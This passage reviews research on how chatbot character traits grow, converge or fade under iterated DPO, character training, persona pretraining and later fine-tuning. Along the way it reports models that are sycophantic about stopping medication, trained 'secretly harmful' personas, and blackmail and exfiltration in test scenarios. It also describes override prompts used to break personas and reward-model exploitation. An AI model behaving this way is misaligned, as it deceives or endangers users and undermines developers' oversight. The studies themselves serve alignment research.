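    start     = latest       # when continuing
    start     = original     # when restarting
    latest    = DPO(start, preferred, rejected, reference = start)
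```

When each round continued from the latest model, the trait grew reliably. Superstition grew in every run that used at least 80 pairs per round, although the seeding had hardly raised it above the original model's level. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each round restarted from the original model, scores mostly stayed flat.

| Training method | Each round starts from | Effect on the trait |
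|---|---|---|
| SFT | original model | mostly steady or fading |
| SFT, hopelessness only | latest model | much the same as restarting |
| Documents | original model | grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Documents | latest model | no significant growth |
| DPO | original model | mostly no growth |
| DPO | latest model | grew in most settings |

Continuing training from the latest model therefore isn't enough to make a trait grow. The training also has to push in a consistent direction, as DPO does here by contrasting the latest model with the original.

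The same distinction appears in the kettle arithmetic, where a mildly favoured joke went from 30% of answers to 90% in three rounds with a moving reference, but would have stopped at 54% with a fixed reference and a fixed reward. In Roe and colleagues' main experiments, a round of DPO used at most 160 pairs and changed the model only slightly. These small changes add up when each round continues from the last, but restarting discards each one before the next. The group changed the starting weights and the reference model together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

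Restarting might offer much less protection if each round were longer. Suppose the original model gives superstitious answers 10% of the time and the latest model 20%. When only one answer in a pair is superstitious, the chance that it's the preferred one is proportional to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance that it's the rejected one to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. With β at 0.1, DPO trained to its theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of a superstitious answer by (0.18 / 0.08)^10, or about 3,300. That would take even a freshly restarted model from 10% to 99.7% in one round.

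The restarted models came nowhere near this, so their training must have stopped far short of the optimum. When the group raised the number of pairs to 600 and kept the learning rate constant, restarted models gained some of the trait, though scores stopped rising after the second round. These results may not hold for a developer who restarts every time but trains closer to the optimum on each round's preferences.

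The DPO experiments also used only one model, with four billion parameters, and small sets of single-question prompts. The group picked open-ended questions partly because traits seemed more likely to show in the answers.

### Emoji, short sentences and variety

In the imitation experiments, the prose usually got worse as a trait grew. One model scored close to the maximum for superstition while writing little except lucky emoji, and a hopeless one kept repeating "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since developers and users would notice such a model. In their own sycophancy runs, however, the answers stayed fluent while praising people for plans such as stopping their medication. In Wang and colleagues' centrist experiment, the slant also grew while the text stayed readable.

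Continual DPO damaged coherence less. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, but in the examples the group examined, average sentence length had fallen sharply by round 4. One answer to a panicking user included the lines "You aren't the storm. You're the shore."

The short sentences may come from the training examples rather than from the trait itself. This loop labels the latest model's whole answers as preferred, so DPO reinforces anything that distinguishes them from the original model's answers. If the bliss examples had shorter sentences than the original model's answers, DPO would amplify the shortness along with the mysticism. Matching the preferred and rejected answers for sentence length would help separate the two.

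The group also measured branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each step. It rose along with superstition, so the model was not simply settling on one stock answer. In three runs with weak penalties and many pairs, both coherence and branching factor fell sharply after round 2 or 3. The effective number of styles in the kettle example also rose and then fell. But branching factor, like other word-by-word measures, can miss sameness on a larger scale.

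### Several rounds with a judge

Roe and colleagues' loop always counted the newer model's answer as the winner, so nobody judged the answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a large reward model in place of human raters over four rounds. In each round, the large model compared answers from the latest chatbot. The researchers then trained a smaller reward model on those comparisons and used the smaller model to train the chatbot.

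Restarting from the SFT model each round gave the most reliable results, especially when the smaller reward model was trained on the comparisons from every round so far. Chatbots that continued from the previous round's weights exploited flaws in the smaller reward model and never recovered. In rounds 3 and 4, their average score from the simulated raters didn't rise above zero. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which presumably left the chatbots with too few different answers to learn from.

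A compromise, starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and finishing points, improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarting. The chatbot had only 410 million parameters, and the group measured approval rather than manner. Restarting did best here because it undid the chatbot's mistakes as well as its drift.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, repeatedly trained models on the models' own answers to maths, programming and general-knowledge problems, each time continuing from the latest version. To measure variety round by round, they took 50 answers per problem from versions of Mistral 7B. Over the rounds, the answers became less varied in wording, in meaning and, for maths, in the equations used. Variety also fell among correct answers. Repeated DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than repeated SFT.

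Accuracy rose at the same time, but mostly levelled off after four or five rounds. The improved models solved some problems that the starting model had got wrong, but the starting model solved nearly all of these when Wu and colleagues gave it up to 64 tries at each. Much of the training had therefore made good answers more likely without adding new ones.

Repeated training can increase the variety of a model's answers at first. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), models trained repeatedly on their own successful solutions to maths problems. The variety of solutions rose over the first two rounds, then mostly levelled off or slipped. Learning to solve more problems can evidently give a model new methods before further training concentrates it on a few. *DIVE* (2025) warns that losses of variety from preference tuning accumulate over rounds, and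 proposes generating more candidate answers and reusing those from all earlier rounds.

These experiments measured variety in problem-solving, which is only loosely related to a chatbot's manner. Answer length is more closely related, and it can change a lot. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of ordinary DPO made a seven-billion-parameter model's answers nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. A penalty on length largely prevented this. *AIPO* (2024) also found that answers became longer and less informative when the reference model changed every round. The paper suggests that the model's own answers were often too similar for the reward model to rank reliably.

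Length is barely a personality trait, but people tend to reward it, as the Chatbot Arena data showed. These results are therefore closer to real feedback than those from Roe and colleagues' loop, which was designed to favour the trait. Roe and colleagues report that *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* found length bias growing in a similar experiment and proved that idealised learners always amplify their initial biases. Their own SFT results suggest that real models often don't behave like those learners.

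### Whether users would keep preferring the trait

In their DPO loop, Roe and colleagues always labeled answers from the model with the trait as preferred over the original model's, so they didn't test what happens when users are indifferent to a trait or dislike it. If users chose superstitious and ordinary answers equally often, the labels would give no overall push either way. If they disliked superstition, the preferred and rejected answers would swap places, and the same compounding should remove the trait.

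The set-up also differs from common practice, in which people often compare two answers from the same model, so their choice depends on what they like rather than on which answer is newer. Roe and colleagues also tried taking the rejected answers from a more recent model, two rounds back, and superstition still grew. But even then, the older answer was always the rejected one.

Users might come to prefer the latest model's manner if its answers changed their tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) considers the simpler case of fixed tastes. It proves that if a model learns only from outputs users have picked, the average reward reaches its maximum and the variation in reward disappears. The answers could still vary if users liked them all equally. Mixing in real data at every round of training limits how far the model can move.

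*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' tastes move toward whatever the model produces. Without fresh human data, any answer with even a slight advantage eventually takes over, and several different answers could do so. A chatbot that happened to start with more dry jokes could end up producing nothing else, for users who had learned to like them. The users' original average taste would not decide the outcome.

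The main evidence that something like this happens comes from Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Their mathematical model has one chatbot and many users who try to estimate the same quantity. The chatbot learns from the users' beliefs, and the users learn from the chatbot without realising that its view already includes their own. Everyone therefore counts the same evidence repeatedly. The group settles on a false belief if

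number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot > 1

Trust is the weight given to someone else's stated certainty, where 1 means taking it at face value. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough to cross the threshold. But a chatbot with a million users may give each of them very little weight. If that weight is one millionth and users' trust in the chatbot is 0.5, multiplying the two by the number of users gives only 0.5, and the group finds the truth. The researchers acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as groups grow, so the threshold may be harder to reach than the formula suggests.

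They also simulated the process with 100 AI agents, each holding an opinion taken from a Reddit debate. Another copy of the agents' model, GPT-4.1 Nano, read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the agents then revised their views. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Consensus can therefore form far from the starting average. But the agents weren't people, and the summarising model wasn't trained during the simulation.

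For evidence about real users, the group analyzed WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations from some 167,000 people over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and looked for a sudden change in the trend whenever the site switched to a new version of GPT. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. Other measures gave mixed results for one of the three. Over the whole year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in those to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

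In an analysis of the most active users that controlled for who they were and how they used the site, the effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't yet know why variety fell. New versions may have suited some tasks better and drawn users toward those tasks.

WildChat also can't show that users' opinions moved toward the model's, because the study measured how varied the users' concepts were, not how close they were to GPT's. A user who stops asking about religion makes the messages less varied, even if their beliefs stay the same. The researchers suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots. A company could keep some users on the old version, give others the new one, and compare which answers each group prefers a few months later.

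## Training a chosen character into a model

In Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, every comparison favoured the trait, and the trait usually grew stronger. A developer can arrange this by writing down the character it wants and rewarding answers that fit the description. If most people prefer plain advice about descaling a kettle, that preference then affects training only as far as the developer allows. Anthropic has used this approach since 2024, alongside other kinds of training, and a mostly academic group has since published a method that anyone can inspect.

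### Anthropic's traits and the reasons behind them

Anthropic first used what it calls character training on Claude 3. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) lists curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits the company wanted. Staff wrote the traits as first-person statements, including one about not just telling people what they want to hear. Claude then ranked its own answers against these traits, according to Askell, and Anthropic trained a reward model on the rankings. Researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour and adjusted the list.

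Anthropic considered but decided against giving Claude the averaged opinions that people fear feedback will produce. It argued that "middle" views are still a single political and moral outlook, even if few people find them extreme. It also rejected having Claude agree with whoever is asking, which it called pandering, or claim to have no views, which would make the model seem more objective than it is. Instead, it trained Claude to be honest about whatever leanings it ended up with and curious about other people's views.

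In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles for Claude with a long constitution that explains the reasons for them. Anthropic believes a model that knows the reasons will cope better with situations the rules don't cover. For example, a model that has learned only to be candid might list every weakness in a draft eulogy, while one that has learned why candour matters might mention only a wrong date. Claude uses the constitution to write training data that Anthropic can use for later models, including conversations, answers that fit the constitution, and rankings of answers. In its announcement, Anthropic gives no measurements of how much the explanations help, and warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution.

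Anthropic said in 2024 that making Claude engaging wasn't the main goal of character training, and that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait. But Anthropic still uses people's preferences in training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions paid workers who choose between answers. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic defines a good answer partly by feedback from people and partly by its own idea of Claude's ideal character, but it doesn't say how much weight each gets.

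Developers can also change a trait themselves in response to users' reactions. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found in testing that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. In one test, the two models continued old conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. These low figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that needed correcting, and in long simulated conversations both models were much less sycophantic than Opus 4.1. Still, Anthropic weakened a chosen trait because of how it might feel to users, and it didn't need a reward model to do so.

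### A recipe anyone can inspect

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of the method. They applied it to three small models that their developers had already turned into assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model learned 11 personas, one at a time:

- sarcastic, humorous, nonchalant, impulsive, poetic and mathematical
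- remorseful and sycophantic
- loving, flourishing (candid, ethical and concerned for humanity) and misaligned (secretly harmful)

The recipe looks like this:

```
constitution = about ten statements beginning "I am ..." or similar
preferred    = answers by a teacher told to follow the constitution
rejected     = answers by the student, told nothing
student      = DPO(student, preferred, rejected)
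reflections  = the student's writing about itself
               + its conversations with itself
student      = SFT(student, reflections)
```

The constitution for the humorous persona includes gentle teasing and thoughtful ways to be light about serious subjects. The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, answers general questions and questions written to bring out the persona. This first stage is called distillation because the student learns to behave like the teacher without seeing the constitution. As in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, training can pass on other habits in the preferred answers along with the trait, so the student probably picks up some of GLM's own manner as well as the humor.

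In the second stage, introspection, the student adds detail that the constitution lacks. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long encyclopaedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. The nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The student also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself, and the final round of SFT uses all 12,000 texts. Maiya and colleagues found the conversations much more varied than the biographies, and say that including them made the finished models less repetitive.

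The personas mostly changed how the models answered rather than what they advised. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in five words. The sarcastic version accused the user of wanting to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one brought up rivers carving stone, but neither told the user where to buy them.

### Staying in character under pressure

A developer can also create a persona without training, for example by putting the constitution in the system prompt. Another method is activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes. To compare these methods with training, Maiya and colleagues gave the models 500 prompts with added instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then predicted from each answer which of the 11 personas the model was meant to have.

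Personas set by a system prompt often gave way to the usual helpful assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas were the most robust on average, and introspection made them more robust.

In a harder test, the original, untrained model answered the user's first message. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue the conversation, which had begun in a different voice. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if the classifier makes no mistakes and falls when it misses a persona or detects one that isn't there. The other rows show how often an AI judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from another method.

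| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to character, distillation only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Return to character, full training (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Introspection clearly helped the models return to character, but the reason is less certain. Introspection also gave them practice at long conversations, and the group didn't test ten-turn conversations about anything except the model's character.

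The coherence results deserve more caution. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher model, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using human raters and other judges. The advantage over prompting also nearly disappears for Gemma, where the margin of error is about 6 points.

The group reports little or no loss of general ability except in the misaligned persona, whose constitution encourages subtly wrong answers. This is mostly true, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% with both the loving and the flourishing personas, well outside the margin of error.

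All of these tests use prompts to try to break a model's character, rather than further training. Suppose the humorous Llama jokes in 95% of its answers, and a developer repeatedly trains it on the mild preference for plain answers from the kettle example, resetting the reference each time. The share of humorous answers would fall to 87% after the first round, 72% after the second and 49% after the third. A deeply trained trait starts at a higher rate, but the same preference still reduces it.

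### One constitution makes different models alike

Character training also affects how much models differ from one another. Maiya and colleagues gave each model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without naming it. A judge then read the model's answer and guessed which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 answers, they could rank about 150 traits by how readily the model adopted them.

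Before training, the three models preferred different traits. Qwen leaned towards being methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between their trait lists was 0.44, and it rose to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving persona. Each model's preferences also became stronger, with some traits moving well up its list and others well down.

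So the models gained character and became more alike at the same time, without any feedback from users. The shared constitution explains part of the convergence, but the shared teacher, which also served as the judge, may explain some of it too. Repeating the experiment with a different teacher for each model would separate the two effects. If several companies wrote similar constitutions, their chatbots might become more alike even if each company had chosen its model's character carefully.

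### Traits that move together

Lambert, who helped develop the open recipe, reports in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that imprinting a character is easy and that the hard part is making the training data match one's intentions. *Side Effects of Character Training* shows how the data can fail to match them. It used the 11 Qwen models that Maiya and colleagues had released and scored each model on all 11 constitutions, including the ten that the model hadn't been trained on.

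The scores come from *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which models respond to moral dilemmas and judge one another's responses against a constitution, without being told which model wrote each one. Judgments from models that score well on the constitution count for more. A model that leads another by 100 points has about 1.8 times its share of the group's trust. On average, training a model on a constitution raised its score on that constitution by 156 points, which gave it about 2.5 times the original model's share. The table shows some of the individual changes. The study uses "goodness" for the persona that Maiya and colleagues call flourishing.

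| Persona trained | Constitution used for scoring | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Sycophancy | +241 |
| Humorous | Humour | +226 |
| Mathematical | Mathematical | +223 |
| Sarcastic | Misalignment | +140 |
| Misaligned | Misalignment | +115 |
| Misaligned | Sarcasm | +52 |
| Flourishing | Goodness | +15 |

The sarcastic model scored higher for misalignment than the model trained to be misaligned, although the sarcasm constitution contains no instruction to cause harm. The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared when the study put the constitution in a system prompt instead of training the model on it. Judges read the prompted answers as obvious irony but the trained model's answers as quietly harmful. The misalignment score is shaky, though, because the method gives the most influence to the judges that seem most misaligned when it scores answers against the misalignment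 constitution. The paper suggests weighting all judges equally in such cases.

Goodness was the trait most easily damaged. Training on any of the other ten constitutions lowered it, even the loving one. The study attributes this to Qwen's developer having already trained the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, which left its goodness more room to fall than to rise. Snapshots taken while the model learned to be loving support this, since its goodness had already fallen during the DPO stage. A developer who keeps adding traits to a well-behaved model could therefore weaken the old ones without anyone rating them down.

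Prompting damaged goodness less than training did, but it was also less reliable. Training on the mathematical constitution raised the model's mathematical score by 223 points, while using it as a prompt lowered the score by 26. The study then combined training and prompting for three personas. Training accounted for 95% of the variation in scores for lovingness but only 43% for misalignment, and a loving prompt undid most of what the misaligned model had learned. How deeply training instills a trait therefore seems to depend on whether the trait is consistent with the model's earlier training. These results come from one small model and one set of dilemmas about AI risk, so they are weak evidence about a poetic manner.

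Training effects that spread beyond the examples can also help a developer. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations where people sought guidance about relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. It trained Opus 4.7 on synthetic examples about relationships, and the model was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was also less sycophantic on subjects that the examples hadn't covered.

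### When users dislike the chosen trait

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and presented honesty as one of its main improvements. According to Anthropic, the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Some users praised the change, but others complained within days. Gizmodo's *Claude Got an ‘Honesty’ Upgrade* quotes one who found the model "too honest" because every answer now came with a caveat, and who missed when it was sometimes wrong without mentioning it.

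Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, collected many more reactions in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Some people said the model hedged constantly, or disagreed for the sake of it and came up with reasons afterwards. The programmer Steve Yegge complained that it objected to anything bold or funny in a draft blog post until the result was mediocre. Many also found it less curious, although curiosity was one of the traits Anthropic set out to train in 2024. If these critics were right, strengthening one intended trait weakened another and made people's writing blander, a problem usually blamed on training with user feedback.

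These are early impressions from people who chose to post them, and they conflict. Dan Shipper of the publication Every called the model a favourite among the leading ones, and Mowshowitz hadn't run into the problems that others described. One user saw the excessive criticism only with the chatbot's memory turned off. Even so, Anthropic changed the model in a direction that a reward based on user votes would probably have discouraged. Findeis and colleagues found that visitors to Chatbot Arena slightly penalise answers that admit uncertainty, whereas Anthropic made the model more willing to express it.

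*Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 more honest partly by dropping a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and dealing with hostile agents, after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. When the testing company Andon Labs had it run a simulated vending machine, it was fooled by dishonest suppliers thirty times as often as Opus 4.7. So training for a practical skill can erode a character trait even when the training doesn't reward charm or agreement.

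### Starting before the model is an assistant

Character training normally begins after a model has read most of its training text. According to Anthropic's "persona selection" theory, the model has by then learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, and later training mainly selects and refines one of them as the assistant. That suggests putting the desired character into the training text itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents, in which an imagined assistant reflects on what it has just read in light of a written constitution. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless, so that the persona wouldn't appear only alongside harmful material. The comments average 53 tokens (words or parts of words) and make up about half a percent of the training text.

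The group trained five models with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each.

| Model | Comments in the training text |
|---|---|
| Standard | none |
| Filtered | none, and no learning from harmful documents |
| Early | throughout |
| Late | only in the final phase |
| Early and late | throughout, then repeated in the final phase |

All five models then went through the same SFT on 300,000 short conversations written in the persona's manner. The early and late models had learned from the same comments, so any difference between them comes from timing.

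The timing of the comments strongly affected the model's values. In moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, the early model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late model and about 18 points less often than the standard one. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the models without early comments ranked learning and creativity highest. It also scored about 14 points higher than the late model on hard questions about the constitution. With smaller models and a fifth of the text, the early model's leads over the late one were only about 4 and 7 points, so the benefit may grow with scale. But comments in the final phase were enough to make the model resist tricks for extracting harmful answers.

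Minder and colleagues measured values by the probability a model gave to each listed option, since models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. Dierking and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers can exaggerate what a user would notice. The persona is also a set of moral commitments, so the results provide little evidence about whether training would instil dry humour in the same way.

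SFT could still hide what pretraining had taught. The early model's advantage on the dilemmas depended on SFT answers that matched the persona, and much of it disappeared when the group used the original answers from its source datasets instead. But SFT didn't have to repeat every value. When the group removed all SFT examples that cited certain articles of the constitution, the early model still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the standard model never cited them.

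The group also tested whether the values survived further training, which none of the other character-training experiments here did. It trained each finished model on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Every model's choices in the dilemmas and its answers about the constitution got worse, though the early models still did better than the others. The models also became much easier to trick. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into the chemistry material prevented most of the damage.

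Training on chemistry weakened this persona, even though the training didn't reward or punish it. Training on ratings from users who disliked the persona would push against it directly. Minder and colleagues list one related question as an open problem: whether the assistant's link to its persona survives reinforcement learning of any kind.

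## Protecting a trained character from later updates

Many chatbot updates, like the chemistry training that weakened Minder and colleagues' persona, have nothing to do with character. A developer who trains a model to write better code or make fewer arithmetic mistakes may find afterwards that it is no longer funny. Several groups have studied this by giving a model a trait or value, training it for something else, and measuring what remains. None used feedback from real users, so their results show how fragile an installed trait can be, but not how training on thumbs-up clicks would affect it.

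### How well installed traits survive

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested two public versions of Qwen3-32B that another group had trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence. One version was trained only on example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other was first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, a step called midtraining because it usually falls between pretraining and SFT. The philosophy is meant to make a model less self-interested, so they measured its effect indirectly, by how often the model chose murder or exfiltration (smuggling data out) in fictional scenarios.

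They then trained both versions on ordinary questions with answers written by Qwen itself. At the worst point, the version trained only on examples had lost 88% of the effect, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. For example, if the original Qwen misbehaved in 50% of scenarios and the philosophy had cut that to 10%, these losses would raise it to about 45% and 26%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Both models' scores on hard science questions recovered during this training, so a developer who tracked only ability would have missed the loss.

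This later training may not have been neutral. If Qwen wrote the answers before it had learned the philosophy, the training taught the model to imitate an earlier version of itself. Still, the midtrained version's advantage fits a finding by Ji and colleagues (2025), described in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour, while behaviour learned in pretraining lasts much better.

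Midtraining gave much less protection when a few of the later training examples conflicted with it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a job in which the model chooses a ship for a trade route. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, then on 8,192 example decisions. When the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice in every example, the model followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the examples, or 2%, showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, the model followed the charter in only 13% of the new cases. A model trained on documents about profit sought profit 92% of the time, but this fell to 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

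A likely reason is that the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 distinguished between them. Preference data could affect humour in the same way. Most pairs of answers about descaling a kettle may differ in length or accuracy, so the few that differ only in the joke would determine whether training strengthens or weakens the model's humour.

The effect also depended on the kind of later training. With a Gemma 4 model and examples that were consistent with both motives, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose profit.

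Anthropic reports a better outcome for Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. They say the alignment gains from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But a model that hadn't seen the documents also became better behaved during that stage, so the later training was pushing in the same direction as the documents. This was a much easier test than the one Baines and colleagues used.

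### Solving problems in character

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives a correct answer the same reward in any tone. It can still change a model's manner, because some manners go with correct answers more often than others. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derive the effect under the usual penalty on drift:

new share of a style ∝ old share × [1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × success rate in that style]

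Suppose a model uses dry humour in 30% of its solutions and gets 60% of those right, compared with 80% of its plain ones. However weak the penalty, humour falls no lower than about 24%, because the formula at most weights each style by its success rate. Further rounds would reduce humour only slightly, since nearly all the answers in both styles would by then be correct. Preference training on the kettle jokes had a much harsher effect because it penalised the joke itself.

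The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems in several ways and tested it on harder problems while it played 16 personas, such as a carpenter or a kindergartener. Stability is the accuracy under the worst persona divided by the accuracy under the best, so 1 means the persona makes no difference. A separate role-playing test, PersonaGym, scores how consistently a model stays in character, with a top score of 5.

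| Training on maths | Average accuracy | Stability | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| SFT | 34.6% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| RL without personas | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RL with mixed personas | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Ordinary RL made the model more stable and slightly worse at role-play. SFT on maths damaged role-play far more. It also produced high stability, but this is not much of an improvement, because accuracy fell both on average and under the best persona.

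Oh and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary RL trains the model only in its default style, so it gets no training in responding to persona prompts. Their remedy, PerMix-RLVR, puts a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt for each training problem and changes nothing else, so the model learns to solve problems while playing a part. Its role-play score was 11% higher than with ordinary RL and also beat the original model's, although the test personas differed from those used in training. The method has two small drawbacks, which are that the developer needs a pool of personas and that accuracy under the best one fell from 49.6% to 48.6%.

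A prompt specified these characters. A trained default persona has no prompt to reinforce it, so the result is only suggestive for the dry-humoured chatbot.

### Mixing the character back in

Replay mixes some of the original character examples into the new training data. It prevented most of the damage in Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment.

The effect is even clearer in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which trained small networks to follow human norms of conduct and then rewarded them only for completing tasks. When one kind of network did not replay its earlier training, it went from breaking the norms less than 0.7% of the time to breaking them 99.9% of the time. The rate passed 99% within five encounters with each situation. Another kind, which replayed its earlier training in full, broke the norms at most 0.01% of the time both before and after the change in rewards.

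Replay can also protect a model's abilities while it learns a character. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions into the impermanence training, the model kept both the philosophy and most of its score on science questions. When they added the same kind of answers afterwards, the score recovered but the philosophy faded. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same questions didn't restore the score, so the source of the replayed text matters as well as its timing.

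Replay requires the developer to store old examples and spend part of every update on them. Reusing old answers also brings back whatever else they contain, which is one way OpenAI's goblins may have passed between models. Preserving a trait through replay is harder when the new data opposes it. Baines and colleagues trained models on a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. This weakened whichever motive the model had started with.

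### Data that restores variety

Some training methods recommended for preventing blandness aim at variety, which is a different goal from keeping a trait. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that fine-tuning can correct too little variety or too much. They measure the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, then divide the model's result by the result for the people it should resemble. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, and a ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as those people do.

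On three opinion surveys, three of the four small chat models tested began with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and fine-tuning on people's real answers brought all four close to 1. On programming problems, where the measure was the similarity of the programs' structures, the models began between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1 from both sides. Training a model to imitate people therefore doesn't have to narrow its range of responses. The range of the examples matters more, as Karouzos and colleagues suspected with Olmo 3.

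The kettle example shows why the right amount of variety isn't enough. If the developer wants jokes in 30% of answers, two answers should share a style with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. A model that jokes in 70% of its answers has the same probability, so its ratio is 1, although it jokes more than twice as often as intended. A model that jokes every time has kept its humour, but its ratio is 1.72. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close enough to the target distribution must have nearly the right variety, but the reverse isn't true. Their method also needs a large sample of answers with the desired spread, which nobody has for an invented character unless they write it.

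Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to keep the breadth of pretraining instead. They label each pretraining document with details such as its topic and the people in it, so the model learns to write a label and then a matching text. SFT then trains the model to write answers that fit given labels, without changing how it chooses the labels. When a user sends a prompt, the model picks a label from the wide range it learned in pretraining, then writes an answer with the polish it gained from SFT.

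This method reduced the loss of variety by up to a factor of six compared with ordinary SFT. For stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. The main drawback is that the pretraining data must be labelled, so a developer can't easily add the method to a finished chatbot. The method also doesn't preserve a tone, because the labels describe what a text is about and SFT can still set the voice. That might suit a developer who wants many different stories from one recognisable narrator.

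### Changing the objective

The simplest change to the objective is a penalty for straying from a fixed reference model. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning models on harmless data about maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then measured how far the models endorsed statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. With 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, endorsement clearly rose under SFT and DPO. It showed no statistically significant change with the penalty or with ORPO, which combines imitation with a contrast between good and bad answers.

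Both methods left the model less capable. The penalty led to smaller gains on the tasks, and after 800,000 tokens the ORPO model solved 60.0% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 73.5% for one of the other methods. The study measured whether bad traits appeared, so its results might not show a good trait fading. A fixed reference keeps losses from building up over rounds, much as restarting did in Roe and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't prevent the first loss.

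Another change is to reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA, which has one model answer each prompt in six numbered roles, with instructions as bare as "You are role 3". The reward for each answer is roughly

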